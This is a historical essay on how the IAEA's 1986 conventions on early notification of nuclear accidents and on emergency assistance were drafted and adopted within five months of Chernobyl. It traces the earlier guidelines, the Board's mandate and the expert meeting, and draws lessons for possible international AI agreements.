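# How the 1986 nuclear accident conventions were drafted and adopted in five months, and what this suggests for AI agreements

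## The IAEA, its treaties and the timetable of 1986

After the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, governments negotiated two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) obliges a State to warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across its borders. The second treaty, on assistance after a nuclear accident or other radiological emergency (the Assistance Convention), sets out how a State can ask other countries for help, and on what terms they give it. Both treaties opened for signature on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident.

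Five months is very fast for a treaty. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) records Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, telling delegates that an organisation with worldwide membership had rarely prepared two conventions in so short a time, and Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997) counts it as a speed record for intergovernmental agreements. The episode therefore bears on whether governments could reach binding agreements in the months after a serious AI accident, and on what would have to exist beforehand.

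### The accident, and how other countries found out

Staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbogenerator could supply power as it ran down, until the stand-by diesel generators started. To keep the test going, they broke their own rules by withdrawing most of the control rods and switching off safety systems, and at 01:24 on 26 April 1986 the reactor's power surged out of control. Fischer, drawing on a 1992 revision of the expert analysis, attributes the surge mainly to the reactor's design, though early accounts mostly blamed the operators. A steam explosion lifted the 1,000-tonne cover plate, a second explosion followed within seconds, and the graphite in the core caught fire. Radioactive iodine and caesium escaped for ten days. The World Health Organization's *Radiation* (2011) describes this as the largest uncontrolled release in the history of the civil nuclear industry.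 Most of the material fell near the plant, but wind carried the lighter particles over parts of Europe. Twenty-eight people died of acute radiation syndrome within three months, and about 116,000 had to leave their homes that year.

Other countries learned of the accident from their own instruments. At around 10 a.m. on Monday 28 April, radiation monitors at the gate of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, sounded as employees walked out. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant, declared an alert and sent home non-essential staff, some 600 people according to Christensen's *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (1986). The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next three hours. Finland and Denmark confirmed that they also had raised readings. Swedish defence researchers concluded from the mix of radioactive substances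 on an air filter in Stockholm that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. They used that morning's wind data to trace the air back to the western Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. they had a list of five candidate sites, including Chernobyl.

Moscow television announced the accident at 9 p.m. local time that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Time magazine reported that Soviet officials had spent the previous six hours insisting that nothing was wrong. The four-sentence announcement named the plant and admitted that a reactor was damaged, but it didn't give the time of the accident, a description of the release or any weather data. The Notification Convention would later require a State to report all three, to the extent that it has the information.

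### How the IAEA takes decisions

All of the IAEA's member States sit in its General Conference, which meets once a year and can hold a special session if the Board of Governors or a majority of members asks for one. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the Conference can decide matters that the Board refers to it. The Board is a smaller group of States, with seats set aside for those most advanced in nuclear technology, and it acts for the IAEA between Conferences. The Director General heads the staff, or Secretariat, which prepares proposals and documents but has no vote.

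Blix, a former foreign minister of Sweden, flew to Moscow in early May 1986 at the Soviet government's invitation, saw the wrecked plant from the air, and discussed with Soviet officials what the Agency might do. In May and June the Board approved the Secretariat's proposals to hold a technical review of the accident with Soviet experts, prepare two conventions, convene a special session of the General Conference, and reassess the Agency's safety programme. Government experts then met in Vienna (the "expert meeting") to write the two conventions, and the Board sent the texts to the General Conference, which adopted them.

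The experts represented 62 States, and a Dutch ambassador chaired their meeting, so what they settled in August was already close to a deal between governments.

### Guidelines, conventions and the steps between

A convention is a treaty that many States can join, and it is binding on those that do. The IAEA had issued guidelines on the subjects of both 1986 conventions shortly before the accident, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions* (1987), but these were only recommendations, which States were free to ignore. The Agency publishes both kinds of text in one numbered series, its Information Circulars (INFCIRC), so a document's INFCIRC number doesn't show whether it is binding. For example, the 1984 guidelines on assistance are INFCIRC/310, and the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is INFCIRC/336.

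Before 1986 nearly all international work on reactor safety was non-binding. Blix told the special session that the Agency's safety standards were highly influential and that some countries had written them into national law, but that no State had to obey them. Aviation and shipping had long had binding international rules. He found the difference unsurprising, because aircraft and ships share airspace and sea lanes and so obviously need common rules, whereas a reactor stands on one State's territory. Chernobyl made that reasoning much harder to defend. In parts of Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, farmers had to keep their dairy cows indoors that spring because of fallout on the grass.

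The two 1986 conventions deal with what States do after an accident, and neither made a safety standard binding. Blix treated mandatory rules for the reactors themselves as a separate and harder problem, partly because reactors differ so much in type and location. Governments were only beginning to discuss that problem, so the quick agreement in 1986 covered only the easier part of the agenda.

A convention becomes binding in stages:

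- Negotiators settle a text. In August 1986 they did this by consensus, which means that they adopted it without a vote because no delegation objected. Consensus is weaker than full agreement, and several experts put reservations about particular provisions on record.
- A conference adopts the text. Adoption fixes the wording and obliges nobody to follow it.
- States sign. For many of them a signature only signals an intention to join.
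- Each State gives its consent to be bound, usually by ratifying the treaty through its own constitutional procedures. The 1986 conventions also allowed a State to consent by signature alone.
- The treaty enters into force, meaning that it starts to bind the States that have consented (the "States Parties"). In 1986 this took only three States and a thirty-day wait.

Years can pass between the second stage and the last, so a treaty drafted quickly may still take effect slowly. Another IAEA treaty, on protecting nuclear material against theft and sabotage, opened for signature in March 1980, and Fischer notes that it took almost seven years to get the 21 ratifications it needed. A convention on liability for nuclear damage took longer. By Watanabe's dates, governments adopted it in 1963 and it entered into force in 1977.

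Two other devices mattered in 1986. A State that cannot ratify at once may declare provisional application, a promise to apply the treaty before it is in force for that State. A State that objects to one provision may join without it by making an opt-out declaration, if the treaty allows one. The Notification Convention, for instance, lets a State opt out of the procedures that would send its disputes to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice.

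### What the two conventions require

The Notification Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies when an accident involves a State Party's reactors, fuel-cycle or waste facilities, or certain other uses of radioactive material, and when a release has crossed or may cross into another State and could matter for radiological safety there. The State Party must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may affect of what happened, when and where. It must also promptly give them any information it has that would help them limit the harm, such as the assumed cause, the make-up of the release and the weather forecast.

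Under the Assistance Convention, a State Party that needs help after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency may ask any other State Party or the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. A State that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and reply, but it has no duty to provide help. The requesting State directs the help within its own territory unless the two sides agree otherwise.

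### The timetable

The main dates come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report to the special session. Day 0 is the day of the accident.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | 0 | Unit 4 at Chernobyl explodes |
| 28 April | 2 | Sweden detects the fallout; Moscow announces the accident |
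| 21 May | 25 | The Board of Governors gives the mandate to draft both conventions |
| 21 July | 86 | The expert meeting opens in Vienna |
| 15 August | 111 | The expert meeting closes with both texts agreed |
| 25–29 August | 121–125 | Soviet experts explain the accident at a review meeting in Vienna |
| 22 September | 149 | The Board commends the texts to member States and sends them to the Conference |
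| 24 September | 151 | The special session opens |
| 26 September | 153 | The special session adopts both conventions; signature opens in Vienna |
| 6 October | 163 | Signature opens in New York |
| 27 October | 184 | The Notification Convention enters into force |
| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The Assistance Convention enters into force |

It is possible to describe the speed as five months, four months or four weeks, and each figure is right for a different clock. Five months runs from the accident to signature. Four months runs from the Board's mandate, which came 128 days before signature. The negotiation itself took four weeks, from Monday 21 July to Friday 15 August. (Watanabe puts the drafting at five weeks, but the dates in the Board's report do not allow for that, and Blix gave four weeks both at the special session and in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the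 Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1986).)

The 1986 case seems to show different things depending on whether one counts the full five months or only the time delegations spent meeting, which was about a sixth of the 153 days. The expert meeting opened 61 days after the mandate, and the Board made its decision 38 days after the meeting closed. Capitals presumably used these intervals to prepare positions and then study the result. But the length of the whole period doesn't explain how 62 States could finish two treaties in twenty working days, and anyone who takes 1986 as a model needs to explain that.

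The diplomatic calendar partly determined the date of the final step. The Conference's rules required a special session to open within 90 days of the Board's request, which came in June. For what the record calls administrative and practical reasons, the Board preferred to hold it immediately before the regular annual session starting on 29 September. That put the opening slightly past the limit, so one of the delegates' first acts was to suspend the rule. An informal group of resident representatives had already drafted the delegates' closing decision before they arrived. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), finished by 19 September, named 26 September as the day the conventions would open for signature.

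Three States consented to be bound by the Notification Convention that same day, according to the IAEA circular containing its text, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), so it entered into force a month later. The Assistance Convention entered into force four months after that. Blix told the General Assembly on 11 November that some 60 States had already signed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties to the Notification Convention, including four international organisations.

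## Guidelines written before the accident

The experts who met in Vienna in July 1986 had instructions to take account of two sets of IAEA guidelines, one on sending help after a nuclear accident and one on warning other countries about it. Attempts to settle these questions in advance had been going on for more than twenty years, and most had produced little.

### Agreements and model texts before 1981

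*Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* (1986), an article by the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Phuong, describes the early history. In 1963 Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden agreed with the IAEA on how they would help each other after a radiation accident, the first agreement of its kind. The next year the General Conference asked the Board of Governors to encourage more of them, each between the Agency and two or more member States. A committee of experts drafted provisions in 1965, a committee of the whole Board revised them in 1966, and in June 1967 the Agency sent its members model bilateral and multilateral agreements. Nineteen years later, the article still described the Nordic agreement as the only one the Agency had concluded with member States, so governments had not used the models.

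Between 1977 and 1982, eleven European countries made bilateral agreements with neighbours without the Agency, mostly on early warning, exchange of information and mutual help. Although France had nuclear weapons, its agreements with Switzerland (1979) and West Germany (1981) covered any event that might have radiological effects across the border, and excepted only information that was secret for military reasons. Their scope was wider than the Notification Convention would later require of any state.

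Austria was also negotiating with all its neighbours, hoping to build a kind of safety zone around itself. It wanted the IAEA to pay more attention to effects across borders, too. According to the IAEA's record of the expert meeting's last session, in August 1986, Austria's expert recalled that its delegation had told the 1979 General Conference that the Agency's work would be incomplete without this. The accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, also happened in 1979.

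### The American proposal and the two expert groups

In 1981 the United States proposed a treaty. The fullest account of the proposal is in *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress. GAO published the report seven months before Chernobyl, so knowledge of the accident cannot have influenced it.

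The proposal dealt with the legal terms on which one country helps another after a major nuclear accident. Three Mile Island had shown how much help that might take: the number of technical support staff on the site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan took part in the recovery. State Department officials saw four problems that governments ought to solve beforehand:

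- People harmed by the accident might sue a helper whose advice turned out badly. The officials doubted that anyone would send help without protection against this.
- Local authorities in the stricken country might tax the helpers' equipment, or a court might seize it.
- It was unclear who would command the foreign teams.
- The two governments might quarrel over the bill.

The question of whether a country has a duty to tell others about its accident appeared further down, in a list of other legal questions. The US expert at the 1986 meeting cited the 1981 proposal as evidence of his government's long-standing interest in conventions on both notification and assistance. But GAO describes that proposal as covering only assistance. The notification convention, which matters more for early warning, seems to have had no such earlier proposal.

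Some European governments doubted that the world needed a convention. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States then proposed a compromise under which experts would study how best to meet the need for mutual assistance. The Board adopted it on 24 February 1982. Few governments disputed that need. In an IAEA questionnaire that year, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help after a serious accident, and some of the other 12 said they would need it in certain circumstances.

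Fifty-four experts from 31 States and two international organisations met from 28 June to 2 July 1982. They kept the substance of the American position but recommended that the IAEA publish it as an information circular, because a convention could take a long time to develop and accept. They wanted a single set of terms that countries could use as a model for bilateral or regional agreements, or that two governments could agree to immediately during an emergency.

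The group's other main recommendation introduced early warning. According to Collins and Emmerson's *The Agency's role in emergency planning and preparedness for nuclear accidents* (1983), it was a request to work out the special planning needed where an accident in one State might seriously affect another. The IAEA therefore convened two more groups. Experts and observers from 22 States drafted the assistance text from 25 to 29 April 1983, and the IAEA published it in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*. Experts and observers from 19 States, including the Soviet Union and the United States, drafted the notification text in May 1984, and the IAEA published it in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*.

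Almost three years passed between the Board's resolution and the second circular, although the 1982 and 1983 groups each sat for only five days. Governments moved much faster in 1986, but by then many of them already knew the subject. All 19 States in the 1984 group except South Africa sent experts to Vienna in July 1986. At least 35 of the 62 delegations came from countries that had worked on the earlier texts in the 1982 group, the 1984 group or both. The attendance lists give only countries, so they do not show whether the same people came back.

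### Why nobody wanted a treaty

GAO reports three objections to a convention. Some countries worried about contingent liabilities, which are commitments to pay if something goes wrong. Some thought that negotiating and ratifying a convention would take too much time and effort. According to the State Department's comments of May 1985, many governments also thought that a worldwide convention would intrude on matters within their own jurisdiction, such as nuclear safety regulation.

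These reasons were all plausible. A government that signs a treaty about the consequences of reactor accidents may well expect the next treaty to be about the reactors. The forecast of a long wait was also reasonable, because States were ratifying the treaty on protecting nuclear material slowly. European countries that already had agreements with their neighbours perhaps also had less to gain from a global one, though this is an inference.

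It is hard to tell exactly which states resisted, because GAO refers only to "some European nations" and "many states." Its account of their motives comes from American officials, whose own proposal had failed. The Netherlands and Sweden co-sponsored the compromise, but they may have done so because they shared the doubts or because they wanted to keep part of the American proposal.

By May 1985, less than a year before Chernobyl, the United States had itself given up on a treaty. The State Department told GAO that it saw "no prospect of an imminent change" and did not think the government should try again. It thought American interests would be safe if US agencies required any country receiving help to first accept the terms in the 1984 guidelines, and that a convention was unlikely to offer better terms. When the US expert said at the end of the 1986 meeting that until recently States "had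 not been ready to adopt such conventions", he was giving an assessment that his government had put in writing before the accident.

Collins and colleagues give a more mundane reason: many people in governments and institutions thought that guidance was good to have but that they would probably never need it, so the documents were left on the shelf. Collins and colleagues thought that putting the most important guidance into legal instruments would make it better known as well as binding.

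The 1985 guidelines had no visible effect on Soviet conduct in April 1986. The Soviet Union had taken part in the group that drafted them, yet fifteen months after their publication it did not announce the accident until Sweden had detected the fallout. It broke no promise, because the guidelines were meant only for neighbouring States that might wish to make an arrangement.

### From the 1985 guidelines to the Notification Convention

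The table sets the main provisions of the IAEA's notification guidelines beside those of the convention.

| Subject | 1985 guidelines (INFCIRC/321) | Notification Convention | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events | Paragraph 3.1: a potential or actual release that might cross or has crossed a border and could be of radiological safety significance | Article 1: an accident in which a release occurs or is likely to occur, has crossed or may cross a border, and could be of radiological safety significance for another State | "Potential" becomes "likely"; a list of facilities and activities limits the scope |
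| Contacts | Paragraph 4.2: States exchange lists of authorities and of contact points on call 24 hours a day, and test the lines frequently | Article 7: States give their authorities and contact points to the IAEA and to each other; contact points are available continuously | The IAEA keeps the central list; the tests disappear |
| Content of the report | Paragraph 4.3.2: seven kinds of information | Article 5(1) and (2): the same seven in more detail, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release | A longer list, limited to the data that the notifying State has |
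| Confidentiality | Paragraph 4.3.4: recipients keep the information confidential | Article 5(3): recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence | The default is reversed |
| Joint planning | Chapter V: neighbours coordinate their emergency plans, exercises and protective measures | No equivalent; Article 9 says States may consider further arrangements | Omitted |

The 1985 guidelines and the 1986 text match most closely in what a State has to report. Article 5 includes everything the guidelines list: the facility, the nature and time of the accident and how it may develop, the characteristics of the release, the weather and water conditions, protective measures off the site, monitoring results, and how the emergency develops and ends. The 1986 text adds the assumed or established cause and asks for details such as the chemical form of the material and the effective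 height of the release, which help forecasters predict where the material will go. Delegates who knew the guidelines would have found little to dispute in these requirements.

Article 1 also closely follows paragraph 3.1 and repeats its phrase "radiological safety significance", which neither text defines. But it replaces a potential release with a likely one, which makes it narrower. Suppose that operators are struggling to cool a reactor and cannot rule out a release, but think they will probably prevent one. Paragraph 3.1 seems to make this reportable if the release might cross a border, and Article 1 arguably does not. The convention also lacks the more practical test in paragraph 3.3 of the guidelines, which was tied to the operator's own emergency plan.

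The convention is more open than the guidelines because the drafters reversed the default on confidentiality. Paragraph 4.3.4 of the guidelines would have had recipients protect everything they received, whereas Article 5(3) of the convention lets them use the information without restriction unless the notifying State marks it as confidential. Argentina's expert nevertheless complained that the clause had begun as a promise of good faith, under which States would use the information to protect health and not for political or commercial ends. He said the confidentiality exception might now make it harder to pass information on. His concern has some merit, because the exception has no limits and the notifying State alone decides when to use it.

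The convention's largest addition to the 1985 guidelines is a role for the IAEA. Under the guidelines, the Agency has no part in an emergency, and neighbouring States contact each other directly. Under Articles 2 and 4 of the convention, the Agency passes each notification on to its members and to other States that the release may affect. This suits an accident like the one in 1986, when fallout reached countries that did not border the Soviet Union and would not have been party to any arrangement between neighbours. The convention also replaces the guidelines' "should" with "shall".

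### What the drafters left out

Chapter V, "Integrated planning", is the most demanding part of the guidelines. Under it, neighbouring States would consult each other on their emergency plans, test the combined plan in exercises and correct any faults they found. They would agree on the size of the emergency planning zones around a plant, compare their instruments and measuring methods, and aim for compatible standards of protection on both sides of the border. Monitoring teams and evacuees would be able to cross quickly, and the guidelines even mention food, reception centres and identification passes for evacuees.

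None of this is in the Notification Convention. Iran tried to include some mention of it by proposing that Article 9, under which States may consider making further arrangements with each other, refer to "advance emergency response planning". The addition would not have obliged States to do anything. Some experts disliked the word "emergency", so the Iranian expert offered to delete it, but the United States still objected. According to the IAEA's record, the US expert held that Article 9 already left States free to make such arrangements and that the convention was fully adequate without them. The Iranian expert withdrew the proposal, though he continued to believe that notification would be useful and effective only if States had planned beforehand.

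Argentina's expert told the same session that the convention did not reflect all of INFCIRC/321, and he wanted technical committees to continue working on chapters III and V. Turkey's expert said that most delegations had come expecting more comprehensive texts, and mentioned that contingency planning was missing from the Assistance Convention.

There is still a good argument for the omission. The 1985 guidelines were meant for States with a common border, and agreeing on evacuation routes makes sense for Austria and Czechoslovakia but not for Chile and Finland. Sweden's expert described the conventions as a general framework that interested countries could fill in through bilateral or regional agreements, with exact trigger levels, cooperation on emergency planning and joint training. Finland and Brazil also welcomed the provisions for such agreements. The argument is weaker because the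 guidelines had also been meant to encourage bilateral agreements, as had the model agreements of 1967, which had led to almost nothing.

The drafters also dropped some of the guidelines' smaller recommendations. These advised States to check their contact lists regularly, set up ways to verify a notification, solve language problems in advance, and try to inform the public on both sides of a border at the same time. They also dropped the recommendation that a neighbouring State should not normally protect its people earlier or more strictly than the State where the accident happened. Few governments would likely have signed that after Chernobyl. Apart from the contact points, nearly everything the drafters kept applies once an accident has begun, while most of what they dropped would have required governments to do work beforehand.

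### From the 1984 guidelines to the Assistance Convention

The IAEA's assistance guidelines already looked like a treaty, and a larger share of them survived.

| Subject | 1984 guidelines (INFCIRC/310) | Assistance Convention | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Section 2: the requesting State has overall control; the helpers' leader directs the team | Article 3: the same | Almost none |
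| Joint contingency plan | Paragraph 3.3: the two sides prepare one in advance | No equivalent | Omitted |
| Costs | Section 5: the requesting State reimburses the helper unless they agree otherwise | Article 7: the helper may offer free help, with regard to the needs of developing countries among other factors; otherwise the requesting State reimburses it | Free help becomes an explicit option |
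| Liability | Section 6: the requesting State shields the helper from claims | Article 10: it does so and also compensates the helper for deaths, injuries and lost equipment | A heavier burden, with an opt-out |
| Privileges and property | Sections 7 and 8: necessary immunities, and no taxes or seizure of equipment | Article 8: the same, with immunity from arrest and prosecution spelled out | More detail, with an opt-out |
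| Ending the help | Section 9: either side may request it after consultation and written notice | Article 11: the same | Almost none |
| Disputes | Section 10: negotiation, then arbitration | Article 13: adds the International Court of Justice | An opt-out from both procedures |

The drafters kept some sentences from the 1984 text almost unchanged. Under that text, if the helper asks, the requesting State should arrange, as far as it is able, for recoverable equipment to be decontaminated before re-export. Article 8(4) keeps this rule and its qualifications but changes "should" to "shall". The four problems that the State Department raised in 1981 became the subjects of Articles 3, 7, 8 and 10.

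The drafters mostly changed the articles about money and legal risk, where a government had most to lose if a recommendation became an obligation. They also put opt-out declarations in those articles, which the guidelines didn't need because they were voluntary.

### How much was already written

The Assistance Convention drew more on the earlier guidelines than the Notification Convention did. By a rough count, eight of the Assistance Convention's eleven substantive articles (those before the clauses on other treaties, disputes, signature, amendment and so on) have a clear counterpart in the 1984 guidelines. The main exceptions are the general duty to cooperate and the long list of tasks for the IAEA. The Notification Convention has nine substantive articles, and only three of them (on which accidents count, what to report and whom to contact) follow the 1985 guidelines closely. Those three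 contain most of its technical content, so the count slightly understates how much the treaty drew on the guidelines. Only the Assistance Convention's preamble mentions the IAEA's work on guidelines.

The closing clauses of the two conventions, from dispute settlement to provisional application, are nearly identical, so the delegates could negotiate them once for both.

In the two months after the Board's decision, the Secretariat prepared a complete working draft of each agreement for the experts to amend. The IAEA later reprinted both drafts in its legal series, next to the two sets of guidelines. Australia's expert called the drafts invaluable. Chile's said that the final texts were more comprehensive and better reflected delegations' interests. Some of the treaty wording that is not in the guidelines may therefore come from the Secretariat's lawyers and not from the four weeks of negotiation.

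Neither set of guidelines mentions nuclear weapons, so the conventions' drafters had no earlier text to draw on for that subject. The 1985 text refers throughout to nuclear facilities and the organisations that operate them, so the question of whether a State should report an accident with a warhead or the fallout from a weapons test did not arise.

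## From the accident to a drafting mandate and a four-week meeting

In May 1985 the State Department saw no prospect that governments would accept a treaty on nuclear accidents. A year later, within three weeks of the Chernobyl accident, Australia, Austria and the leaders of seven large industrial democracies had each called for at least one such treaty, and the Soviet leader had proposed a conference to discuss early warning. These governments wanted rather different things, and the IAEA's Board had to turn their proposals into a task that experts could finish.

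### Who asked for what in May 1986

Australia was among the first countries to push for negotiations. According to the IAEA's record, its expert later told the closing session of the expert meeting that Australia had played a major role in launching the negotiations in early May and bringing them to the Board. Australia proposed two agreements, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. It wanted both to be as comprehensive and as widely supported as possible, but these aims turned out to conflict. In an earlier statement, held in PM Transcripts, an archive of Australian prime ministers' papers, the government said it had for years supported IAEA efforts towards a nuclear safety convention, but too few other countries had. It now thought governments should look again at international arrangements, particularly for early warning and emergency assistance.

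About a week after the news from Chernobyl broke, the leaders of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada met in Tokyo. On 5 May, they and representatives of the European Community urged governments to draw up a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay". The text at the Reagan Library (1986) describes them as "moving forward from the relevant IAEA guidelines", so they already had a starting point in mind. They welcomed the IAEA's work on mutual emergency assistance but did not propose a convention on it, although the American proposal of 1981 had dealt only with assistance. The Japan Times' *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns* (2017) reports from declassified diplomatic records that Japan, the host, had worked to soften what the leaders said about the accident. The next day, at Japan's request, the IAEA sent the leaders' statement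 to all its members as *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986).

Belgium's foreign minister, Leo Tindemans, instead put a proposal to the European Community on 7 May. According to the IAEA's record, Belgium's delegate later told the special session that the proposal addressed three problems: countries had no organised way to exchange information, collaborated poorly on food standards, and lacked common safety criteria for nuclear facilities.

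Helmut Kohl, the West German Chancellor, asked for a meeting rather than a particular treaty. He suggested that the world's nations examine the accident's causes and consequences and work out how to make all nuclear installations safe. West Germany also urged the IAEA to hold special sessions of its Board and General Conference, and Austria's expert credited West Germany for this in August.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, spoke on 14 May, and in June a British minister told the House of Lords that Gorbachev had suggested a specialised conference under the IAEA on questions including safety and early warning (Hansard, 1986). Soviet delegates described the larger aim as an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. The programme they brought to Vienna in September included notification and assistance, a data bank on background radiation, a new generation of safer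 reactors, and a treaty against military attacks on nuclear installations.

On 15 May the Austrian Chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed to his parliament that governments quickly conclude conventions on early notification and on assistance. (The IAEA's record of the special session misprints the year as 1985.) Australia wanted the same two treaties, but Austria saw them as only a start. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. Its foreign minister told the special session that he also wanted binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could verify, a role for neighbouring States from the planning stage of a plant, and a treaty on compensation. He thought all this would make reactors safer during a transition that might end with every country giving them up.

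Before the Board's June meeting, Denmark, which had also renounced nuclear power, sent all IAEA members a memorandum with its views on a notification agreement. The Board had already ordered the drafting, so Denmark was trying to influence the content. In August, its expert said that the draft did not reflect all of Denmark's views, but he supported it.

These governments disagreed about whether assistance needed a treaty, whether reactor safety should come first, and whether nuclear power had a future. Early warning was the most common element. A duty to warn neighbours is useful to a government that wants to close reactors and to one that wants to build more, so the governments could agree on it without settling the larger argument. It is harder to say whose initiative mattered most. The Tokyo statement was written at the time, but Australia's account of its own role dates from the day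 the experts finished, when Australia had a reason to claim credit.

### The Board's decision of 21 May

West Germany got its special session of the Board, and the IAEA's *Statement Summarizing Decisions Taken at the Special Session* (1986) reports its decisions. On 21 May the Board ordered a meeting of governmental experts to draft the two agreements that Australia and Austria had proposed, rather than the Tokyo leaders' single convention. But it followed the Tokyo leaders in telling the experts to take account of the existing guidelines. The same day it ordered a technical review of the accident, according to the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986).

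The Board excluded the most contentious subject from the experts' task: whether any safety standards for reactors should be binding. It asked the Secretariat to convene a separate group of government experts to consider that question later in 1986. A State that disliked binding reactor standards therefore had no need to resist the July meeting over them.

The mandate was loose. Italy's expert quoted the Board as asking for "early notification and comprehensive information about nuclear accidents with possible transboundary effects", and the Secretariat repeated the phrase "with possible transboundary effects" in June when it described the planned agreement. The phrase limits the subject to accidents that might affect other countries. As quoted, the mandate leaves open how serious the effects must be and whether an accident with a weapon counts.

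Both questions came up during the drafting. Some experts objected that a proposal from Austria, Italy and Switzerland, which would have required notification in more cases, fell outside the mandate. The Italian expert replied that a decision covering a whole set of measures was hardly a precise mandate, and that the Board had not mentioned radiological significance. Judging by the quoted wording, he was right. The Board was probably able to decide within a month of the accident partly because it left such questions for the experts to argue about in the summer.

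### The 61 days before the experts met

The Secretariat had to write the working drafts of both agreements and organise the August review. It also drafted an expanded nuclear safety programme for 1987 and 1988, which the Board examined at its May and June meetings.

On 13 June the Board asked for a special session of the General Conference. The Secretariat then told all member States, in the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986), that the session would open in Vienna on 24 September. The experts had not yet met, and the agenda said only that the Conference "may have before it" two draft agreements. It also allowed for a declaration or resolution, so the session could have gone ahead without any treaty.

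The deadline was therefore set 38 days before the experts started work. If they failed, ministers would arrive in Vienna less than six weeks after the meeting ended, with the world's press watching, and have nothing to sign. At the end of the meeting, the Soviet expert remarked on the "tight time-limits". The US expert's stated reasons for going one step further towards a compromise were the Board's June request, the calls from national leaders and the public's wish for quick results.

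### How the expert meeting worked

Representatives of ten international organisations, including the World Health Organization, the World Meteorological Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization, joined the experts from the 62 States. All five recognised nuclear-weapon States (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) attended. So did India, Pakistan and Israel, as well as Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other.

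The meeting elected L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, the Dutch representative to the international organisations in Vienna, as chairman. His three vice-chairmen came from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany, so the officers came from both sides of the Cold War and from developing countries. All four already worked at their countries' missions to organisations in Vienna, and presumably knew the Agency and many of the delegates.

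Much of the negotiation took place in three working groups:

- Working Group A dealt with the scope of the Notification Convention, meaning which accidents its first article would cover. This was the hardest question of the meeting.
- Working Group C dealt with the final clauses and with editing. On the last day it was still making changes as small as replacing "Agency" with the Agency's full name.
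- The record of the closing session doesn't give the subject of Working Group B. The terms of assistance are the likeliest candidate, since they were the largest block of substance that neither of the other groups is known to have handled.

The experts worked through successive versions of the Secretariat's drafts. The third revision of each text is dated 13 August, which suggests roughly one new version a week. By then most of the wording was stable, except for Article 1 of the Notification Convention. The chairman's report to the Board included five alternative proposals for that article, at least two of them dated 13 August or later.

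Van Gorkom resolved a deadlock over scope in the last day and a half of the meeting. On the evening of 14 August, the chairman of Group A reported on its efforts to agree on scope, but the question was still open when the meeting adjourned. That same day, the chairman of Group C had helped to solve a separate problem raised by Luxembourg. The next morning several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try again on scope in light of that success. He and the chairman of Group A talked privately with those who had made the competing proposals, then sounded out the nuclear-weapon States. When the final session opened at 4.30 p.m., he presented a new one-sentence article that everyone was prepared to accept.

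Group C had also met that morning and decided that neither treaty should contain an article on reservations. A reservation is a statement a State makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a provision's effect on itself. Some treaties forbid reservations and some list the ones they allow. Egypt's expert pointed out that without an article on reservations, the general rule would apply, and a State could make any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. He expected difficulties because the parties would have to agree on what the object and purpose were. But the decision saved the experts from negotiating a list in August. Indonesia's expert immediately announced that his government, if it joined, would make a reservation against compulsory settlement of disputes.

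Van Gorkom invited the experts to make any statements they wanted in the record, which would go to the Board with the texts. Thirty-six made statements, many of them complaints. He then asked whether the experts would approve the two conventions, and they approved both. The session closed at 6.25 p.m., less than two hours after it had begun.

### Why nobody blocked the texts

Consensus gave each of the 62 delegations a veto. They could still agree in four weeks because a delegation deciding whether to object had to compare the draft with having no treaty, rather than with the treaty it would have liked. Nearly all of them wanted early warning, and most worried more about an accident across the border than about any clause in the draft.

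Several States objected to the drafts but did not block consensus. India's expert said that the drafts had "congenital defects" and that the result would let some countries get what they wanted while the rest conformed to a new discipline. He called this wholly unsatisfactory, then said India had decided not to obstruct the consensus. Iran's expert had said earlier that he would block it, but he gave way in the hope that the convention would be a first step towards wider coverage. Spain had repeatedly said it would not join the Notification Convention unless the experts accepted its proposals, but it went along with the consensus after the nuclear-weapon States explained what they would do voluntarily.

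The experts also had little reason to object because approving the text did not commit their governments to anything. Luxembourg's expert did not block the Assistance Convention, though he said his government was very unlikely to sign it. Italy's expert went further, saying he could not join any consensus on the scope of the Notification Convention and reserving Italy's position until the special session. That did not count as a formal objection, and the experts still adopted the text by consensus. Australia's expert noted that no country could give its formal position until its government had had time to study the outcome. Delegations could therefore record their disagreement in August and leave the final decision to ministers in September.

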